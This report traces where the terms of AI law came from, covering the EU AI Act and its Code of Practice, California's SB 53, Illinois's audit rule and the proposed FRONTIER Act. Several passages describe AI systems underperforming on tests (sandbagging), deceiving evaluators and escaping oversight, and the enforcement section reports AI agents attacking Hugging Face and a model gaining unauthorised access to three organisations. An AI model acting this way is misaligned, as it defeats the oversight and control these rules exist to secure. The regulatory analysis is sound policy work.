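European legislators wrote their own terms for advanced AI models in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since August 2024. The experts who later drafted the Code of Practice to explain the resulting duties took much of the Code's vocabulary from developers and researchers. In a few lines, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter expands those lines into ten commitments.

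### The AI Act's own terms

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The term "general purpose AI" did not come from developers. EU member states were using it in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the European Parliament preferred "foundation model", a term coined at Stanford and also used in Biden's executive order, but negotiators left it out of the final text of the AI Act.

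The stricter duties apply to a general-purpose model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

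"Systemic risk" is an older regulatory term. Bank supervisors use it for failures that spread through the financial system, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks such as effects on elections. Unlike California's "catastrophic risk", systemic risk does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A model that greatly strengthened election manipulation could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone.

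The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as carrying systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

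What counts as a high-impact capability changes as the technology advances, but the compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission uses its power to change it, which it had not done by July 2026. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might be among the best in the world one year and far behind two years later, and the presumption would still apply until its developer rebutted it. The Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that only five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement from the drafting experts warning that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

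These legal terms originated independently, but Recital 110 in the Act's preamble contains wording that companies had used earlier. It lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" and help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". Seven companies had used almost the same words in their White House pledges in July 2023, and the G7 repeated them that October in its code of conduct for developers. The wording probably reached the recital through the G7. The recital guides how courts and officials interpret the Act but creates no duties.

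### How experts drafted the Code

The European Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024 to lead four working groups. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for systemic-risk models. The nine people who led those three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

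Some of the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had worked with developers' staff before and already knew the vocabulary of system cards. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, for example, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities.

The groups produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each. Hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that these workshops gave developers privileged access, while others had to make their case mainly in large plenary meetings and surveys.

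In their July statement, the chairs said they had incorporated feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" and made difficult trade-offs. They did not address the complaint about the workshops. Access alone does not prove influence, and the changes between drafts are mixed evidence of it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Key performance indicators (KPIs), measures of whether a company keeps its commitments | In the second draft; dropped from the third | None |
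| Commitments for systemic-risk models | 16 in the third draft | 10, after mergers |
| Discrimination | A named systemic risk in the first draft; optional in the third | An example that companies must draw on when they list possible risks |
| Automated AI research | A separate risk in the first draft | Part of "loss of control" |
| Protection of whistleblowers from retaliation | A separate commitment in the third draft | One example of a "healthy risk culture" |
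| Independent outside assessment | A separate commitment in the third draft | A duty in an appendix, with exceptions |

Companies gained most from the removal of the KPIs, which would have given officials something definite to check. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Whistleblower protection also weakened, because a company can now point to other signs of a healthy culture. However, after several members of the European Parliament criticised the third draft for making fundamental rights optional, the final text gave those rights more weight.

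More than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, complained about the burden and asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. To address concerns about burden, the chairs urged the Commission to keep the number of companies covered small and to let smaller firms provide less detail.

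### What signing does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Many signatories make no systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter does not affect them.

Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission presents as more work and less certain. The Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so signing gives no immunity. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking a promise that goes beyond what the Act requires.

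### The safety chapter and its precedents

Most parts of the chapter have a counterpart in the developers' own documents.

| Part of the chapter | Closest developer precedent | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Four specified systemic risks | The four areas of OpenAI's 2023 framework | A duty to look for other risks as well |
| Safety and Security Framework | Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks | Unredacted access for a regulator |
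| Systemic risk tiers | Capability thresholds | A justification, sent to the regulator, of why the tiers keep risk acceptable |
| Safety margin | Anthropic's sixfold margin; Google's alert thresholds | A duty to allow for safeguards that fail |
| Model Report | System cards | Random samples of test results; plans for the next six months |
| External evaluation | Outside tests of GPT-4 and later models | A definition of independence, and minimum conditions for access |
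| Serious-incident reports | No comparable developer deadlines | Deadlines of two to 15 days |

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These correspond one to one with the four areas OpenAI tracked in 2023. OpenAI had dropped persuasion by the time the Code appeared, but the Code kept the corresponding risk, harmful manipulation, so it does not simply follow OpenAI's policy at the time. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework*, based on the Code's March draft, already lists the same four risks.

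The Code attributes its choice of risks partly to the international approaches in recital 110. The British government had also used "loss of control" in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published for its 2023 summit. A common source is therefore the best explanation for the list.

Signatories must also search for a wider range of risks. The Code's examples go well beyond any definition of catastrophic risk in American law, and include risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, "non-human welfare" and democratic processes. Developers had done little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

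#### Tiers and margins

For each specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier above what its current model has reached. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 to define its next safety level before needing it, but later dropped the promise. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. OpenAI set an informal precedent when it predicted in its o3 system card that its models would soon help novices make biological threats.

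As in California, each company chooses its own tiers. The Code requires the company to explain how those tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, which most companies had avoided doing. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies in their study scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

The Code sets no size for the safety margin, but the margin must be "appropriate" and allow for improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a company's next cyber tier begins when a model solves 60% of a set of expert challenges, and a new model solves 52%. If earlier models typically gained ten percentage points in the months after release, as users built better tools around them, a sensible margin would treat the new model as having reached the tier. Anthropic's original sixfold margin was more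 precise, but it covered only growth in effective compute.

A company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Developers had made a similar commitment in Seoul, but California legislators left such a requirement out of SB 53. The company first decides which risks are acceptable, but it must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

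#### Governance and outside testers

The chapter's rules on corporate governance come more from banking than from AI. A company can satisfy them by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk, putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring it, and having internal auditors check the process. Among the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such an officer in detail. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit.

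Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model before release. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, and they need enough time, for which the Code treats at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. A company is exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the new model raises no materially new risk and scores no higher than an earlier model that counts as safe. Models released before July 2025 can count as safe without the Code's full assessment, so a company could use an old model to exempt a similar new one.

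After release, a company must give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Developers had worked with outside testers for years but had set the terms themselves.

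The technical passages use researchers' language throughout, including "helpful-only" models, like the version of o3 in OpenAI's biological tests, and "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The Code also requires a description of how a company wants its model to behave, "often known as a 'model specification'". The phrase "often known as" indicates that the term was already in use, but the passage cites no company, so the matching wording does not document borrowing.

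The Code requires frameworks and tests to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so requiring only best practice would let the industry set the standard.

#### Serious incidents

Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The AI Act already used deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, and EU law on medical devices had used the same three before that, so these deadlines did not come from AI developers.

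The five-day category is the most important difference from California's SB 53. It covers cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Companies must also track "near misses", an idea familiar from aviation, because a pattern of them may show that a safeguard is failing.

The Code also defines "deception", which California's legislators did not. The term covers behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but the Code requires evaluators to look for such deception and companies to take it into account.

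### The Model Report and California's transparency report

A Model Report and a Californian transparency report both accompany a new model. The Californian report informs the public, while the Model Report gives a regulator enough evidence to check the company's conclusions.

| Subject | EU Model Report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | When the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later if the company files an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith | When the developer deploys the model |
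| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Not required |
| Test evidence | All relevant results, the methods, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | A summary of the results |
| Outside evaluators | The access and resources they had, and any available reports | The extent of their involvement |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
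| Updates | Normally every six months for a company's most capable models | A new report for a substantially modified model |

The Model Report includes much of what California's legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025, such as the reasons for release and the terms on which outsiders tested the model. The AI Office would learn if an evaluator had only three days with an early version, and could compare that with the 20 business days in the Code.

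Under the Code, the public sees less than the AI Office does. A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. By comparing two public documents, the Midas Project found that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's cards. An outside group could not make the same check on a confidential Model Report and would have to rely on the AI Office to make it.

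A company can combine the documents, since it may give the AI Office a public link instead of a confidential file. A sufficiently detailed system card could then serve as both the public summary in Europe and the transparency report in California. But few companies would want to publish everything the Model Report requires, particularly their training plans for the next six months, so most would probably send the AI Office a long confidential report and publish a shorter system card.

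### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's availability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

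The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They had also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, partly because of gaps in existing legal protection, and the office opened one in August.

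The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The voluntary Code has thus become a practical benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it.

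The first difficult cases came from the summer's security incidents. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests concerned the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The requests are not findings that either company broke the law.

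Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in a test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) concludes that the Act imposes some duties during development but leaves purely internal tools largely outside any formal regime. The Code covers more, because signatories promise to manage risks and track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more by signing the Code than the Commission can enforce.

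Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, and linked to that report in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. California concluded that the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. However, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Benifei may not have known about the notice, or OpenAI may have sent it after publishing the post.

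Outsiders have few ways to check how many Model Reports companies have filed or how good the reports are. The AI Office must keep the information in them confidential, and the Code does not require it to publish a list of the reports. The companies' system cards and compliance frameworks are public. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the Code's four risk categories.

### Standards that could replace the Code

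Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code only until the EU adopts a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives companies that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the duties it covers.

Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The Commission's original request for standards, made in 2023, covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties in Article 55. The work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk rules. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

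The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. In an account from December 2026, Mätzler says developers can sign the Code or meet its requirements by other means, and mentions no standard they could use instead. The Code's drafters recommended a review about every two years, so they may have to revise the text before a standard replaces it.

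## Terms from outside the developers, and terms the law gave back

American and European legislators took several central terms from people outside the AI companies. Academics coined "foundation model", and a nonprofit promoted the "independent verification organizations" in the FRONTIER Act. But developers' employees co-wrote some of the research behind these terms, so a term that appears in no system card may still have come partly from the industry.

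### "Foundation model"

More than 100 Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in an August 2021 report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They wanted a name for models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, and thought "language model" was too narrow because the same training method also worked for images. They chose "foundation" to convey that other products are built on such a model and that the model is incomplete on its own.

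The Illinois General Assembly defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", and California uses the same definition. The conditions about broad data and adaptability restate Stanford's definition, which does not include "generality of output". The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 has all three conditions in the same order and almost the same words. EU negotiators later dropped the term, but the definition is now law in American states.

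No record shows how the Parliament's wording reached California. But California's wording matches the Parliament's and the idea came from a university, so the term originated independently of developers.

### "Frontier model" and the 10^26 line

People in the industry already used "frontier" loosely for leading models when *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the word a regulatory meaning in July 2023. Its more than 20 authors, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum and published their own definition.

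| Text | Date | What makes a model a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | 6 July 2023 | It is highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum announcement | 26 July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models and can perform many kinds of task |
| State frontier laws | From 2025 | Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations |

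The state laws kept the name but replaced both tests with a measurement. A model stops being a frontier model under the Forum's definition once other models catch up, but it keeps that status permanently under the statutory definition, even if it turns out to be harmless.

*Frontier AI Regulation* also suggested, as one simple approach, treating any foundation model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure less than four months later. The order cites no source for it, so the match alone doesn't show that the figure came from the paper, which developers' staff helped to write. A system card is an unlikely source, because OpenAI had declined to disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that amount at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

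The state laws count later training as well as the original run toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model. Connecticut's SB 5, which is not one of the three frontier laws, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue in its protections for whistleblowers at AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

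Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objected that fixed thresholds of this kind eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply, because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary. They can also miss advanced models, as many did when companies began to improve "reasoning" models through reinforcement learning instead of larger initial training runs. Ball put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. If that means the same computation produces five times the result each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years.

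The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. That would address the complaint about small firms, but a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold would stay outside the law unless Congress acted.

Ball preferred to regulate companies, and legislators have partly done so. California's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could fall below California's revenue threshold but still meet the federal thresholds.

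### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a private body with a government licence to judge whether an AI developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. The idea goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license competing private regulators, and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. Clark was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield, a law professor, advised OpenAI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

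Ball, then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, proposed a voluntary version in April 2025. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify that they had met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wanted several such bodies to compete on cost, methods and standards because he thought a single regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Ball thanks Clark in the paper, along with dozens of other people, so the two had talked, but this doesn't show that Clark shaped the proposal.

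SB 813, a California bill that Fathom supported in 2025, followed a similar plan under the name "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Some of the FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking a licence, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence from the industry, and methods that new technology has made obsolete, closely resemble those in SB 813. The federal name appeared in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists verification organisations among that draft's requirements for frontier models.

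Fathom says it "developed and championed" the model and takes no donations from frontier labs or other corporations. The resemblance to SB 813 supports its account. The best classification is a common source, because the proposal passed through academics, a nonprofit and at least one developer's employee, but not through system cards.

By the time the proposal reached Congress, verification had become compulsory for the very largest developers, and the legal protection had moved from the developer to the verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from its wilful misconduct. Without that immunity, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also mean relying mostly on the threat of losing a licence, rather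 than the threat of a lawsuit, to keep verifiers careful.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems instead of pleasing the companies that pay them.

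A developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to a report, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that plan. The Under Secretary would receive both the report and the opinion. The bill sets penalties for failing to file these documents but none for rejecting the correction, although later regulations might add them. If the danger became imminent, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a danger becomes imminent.

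### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. It gives no formula and does not specify whose benefits count.

One way to apply the test is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and carries a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which puts the harm at $13 trillion and the expected harm at $1.3 billion. The model would pass easily, and would fail only if the chance of disaster rose above about one in 650. A verifier could reasonably give more weight to mass death than this calculation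 does, but the definition would not require it.

The test also measures the total rather than what one more precaution would achieve. If a $10 million safeguard halved the risk in this example, it would prevent $650 million in expected harm. The model already passes without it, so the definition alone would not require the developer to add it. In American negligence cases, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and leaving out this safeguard would be hard to defend on that basis. A developer could therefore pass the federal test and still lose a negligence case. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says that generally applicable state laws would remain in force.

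Some developers were already weighing benefits before the bill. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 treats a model's benefits as a consideration alongside its risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's early frameworks instead required certain safeguards for any model that reached a dangerous level, however useful it was. The bill's test is closer to American drug regulation, in which the Food and Drug Administration has long asked whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The wording had a precedent in SB 813, which made "acceptable" mitigation of risk the standard for a private body's plan.

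OpenAI was promoting its own federal proposal when the term reached Congress. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the company published its blueprint on 2 June, the same week that the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited congressional leaders. The draft already defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The two documents were published too close together to show which side influenced the other. Because there are older precedents in drug law and SB 813, the test is best classed as having a common source.

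### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Illinois's frontier law. A company that reaches that size later has 90 days. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report.

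Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it covers the developer's obligations under the act, while Wilson Sonsini refers to the framework requirements. The statute's wording is "this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so an auditor would not have to check whether the company met the 72-hour legal deadline for reporting an incident, unless the company had also broken an incident procedure in its own framework.

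Much of the Illinois audit requirement comes from financial auditing. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants have used since the 1940s. The attention to internal controls resembles that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Illinois also prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The immediate source was probably SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which contained nearly the same passage on internal controls and senior personnel.

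Accountants have detailed standards for auditing a company's books, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for frontier AI safety. This may be why the FRONTIER Act's otherwise similar audit clause refers to generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) estimated that the delay to 2028 gives both groups about a year and a half to build the expertise.

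The comparison with accounting also fails for a more basic reason. An Illinois auditor checks a developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote, while a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that an outside body wrote. If the framework promises two days of testing by the developer's own staff, and they spend two days testing, the developer has complied. The auditor does not have to judge whether two days are enough.

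The FRONTIER Act separates the two questions and gives them to different organisations.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with Section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's other protections adequate? |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and development costs of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and development costs of at least $10 billion over three years |
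| Who does it | A qualified third party, without a licence | A qualified third party, without a licence | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What officials receive | A redacted report | A redacted report | The full report |

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but asked for further improvements. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report that OpenAI quoted on red-teaming, founded AVERI after leaving the company. Germer (2026) was less satisfied, and argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. For example, an auditor who arrives in December can read a report saying that managers weighed a risk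 in March, but needs a record from March to see what they knew then.

### A law about uses instead of models

Almost none of the vocabulary in the AI Act's rules on "high-risk AI systems" comes from frontier developers. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants, grading students or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product like a medical device. The amount of computation used to train a system doesn't affect this classification, so even a small program that ranks CVs can be high-risk.

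The European Commission proposed these rules in April 2021, ten months before Meta published its first system card. Officials adapted them from EU product safety law, which had long required manufacturers of goods such as toys and machinery to assess their products, keep technical files and attach a CE mark. The high-risk rules therefore use terms from that law, such as "conformity assessment" and "placing on the market", rather than "red-teaming" or "capability thresholds".

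The Act and the model card overlap more in content than in vocabulary. The Act requires instructions that state a system's intended purpose and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 included both. Neither text had to be the source for the other, though, because product labels already stated intended uses and discrimination law already compared groups.

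The high-risk rules are law but, after this year's postponement, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Statutory terms in developers' documents

Since late 2025, developers have also taken terms from the law, as OpenAI's two frameworks show. The company published its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, five months after the act took effect.

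| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's voluntary safety policy | Compliance with frontier AI laws |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers one to three |
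| Name for a reportable event | None from statute | "Critical safety incident", from SB 53 |
| Models that escape oversight | A subject for further research | A risk from internal use, in almost the same words as SB 53 |

The newer document's risk categories and tiers match the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI combined European and Californian vocabulary in one document.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 but later signed the Code, and the subject returned to its documents under the European name, "harmful manipulation." The company's reasons for dropping persuasion had not necessarily changed, but it now had a legal reason to assess it.

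Developers do not always use a compliance document's new terms in their system cards. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework's categories in its cards, which prompted the Midas Project's complaint in September 2026. Anthropic's card from the same month, however, refers to the company's compliance framework.

Illinois may soon change the format of the cards as well. From January 2027, large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which California and New York do not require. Illinois's system card clause may not exempt developers from this rule, because it deems a card to satisfy the paragraphs on a report's contents, and the format rule is in a separate paragraph. A developer that publishes its card only as a PDF might therefore need to add a data file.

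## Whether borrowed terms make the law more accurate

Developers and legislators can both coin legal terms that describe a danger well or badly. Four tests help to judge the accuracy of terms from either source. A drink-driving limit passes all four, so it is a useful comparison.

- **Measurable:** the term refers to something people can measure. A breath test expresses a driver's alcohol level as a number.
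- **Repeatable:** different people who measure it get about the same result. Two calibrated machines normally agree.
- **Relevant:** the measurement tracks the harm that legislators want to prevent. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood crash more often.
- **Durable:** the term stays valid as circumstances change. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did 50 years ago, whereas AI models change every few months.

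| Term | Measurable | Repeatable | Relevant | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (Executive Order 14110) | Partly: officials can see who tested and what they found | No: results depend on the testers' skill and time | Yes, if testers look for the right dangers | Yes: testers can change their methods |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | Its existence, yes; its strength, only roughly | Assessors rank the same companies differently | Only if the company's promises are strong | Yes, but the company can weaken it |
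| System card used as a transparency report (SB 53) | Publication, yes; adequacy, no | No: companies run different tests | Partly | Only if the tests in it keep up |
| Capability threshold (SB 53) | Sometimes | No: each company sets its own | Partly: tests measure ability, not harm | Only if companies keep replacing their tests |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Deaths and damage, yes; probability, hardly | No | Yes, for single large incidents | Yes |
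| Deceptive techniques (SB 53) | Partly: a model's actions leave records, but its purpose does not | Doubtful | Partly | Less so as models reveal less of their reasoning |
| Systemic risk tiers (EU Code) | Yes: the Code requires it | Not between companies | Partly | Yes, if companies update them |
| Frontier model (state laws) | Yes: more than 10^26 operations | Yes, for anyone with the training records | Weakly | No |

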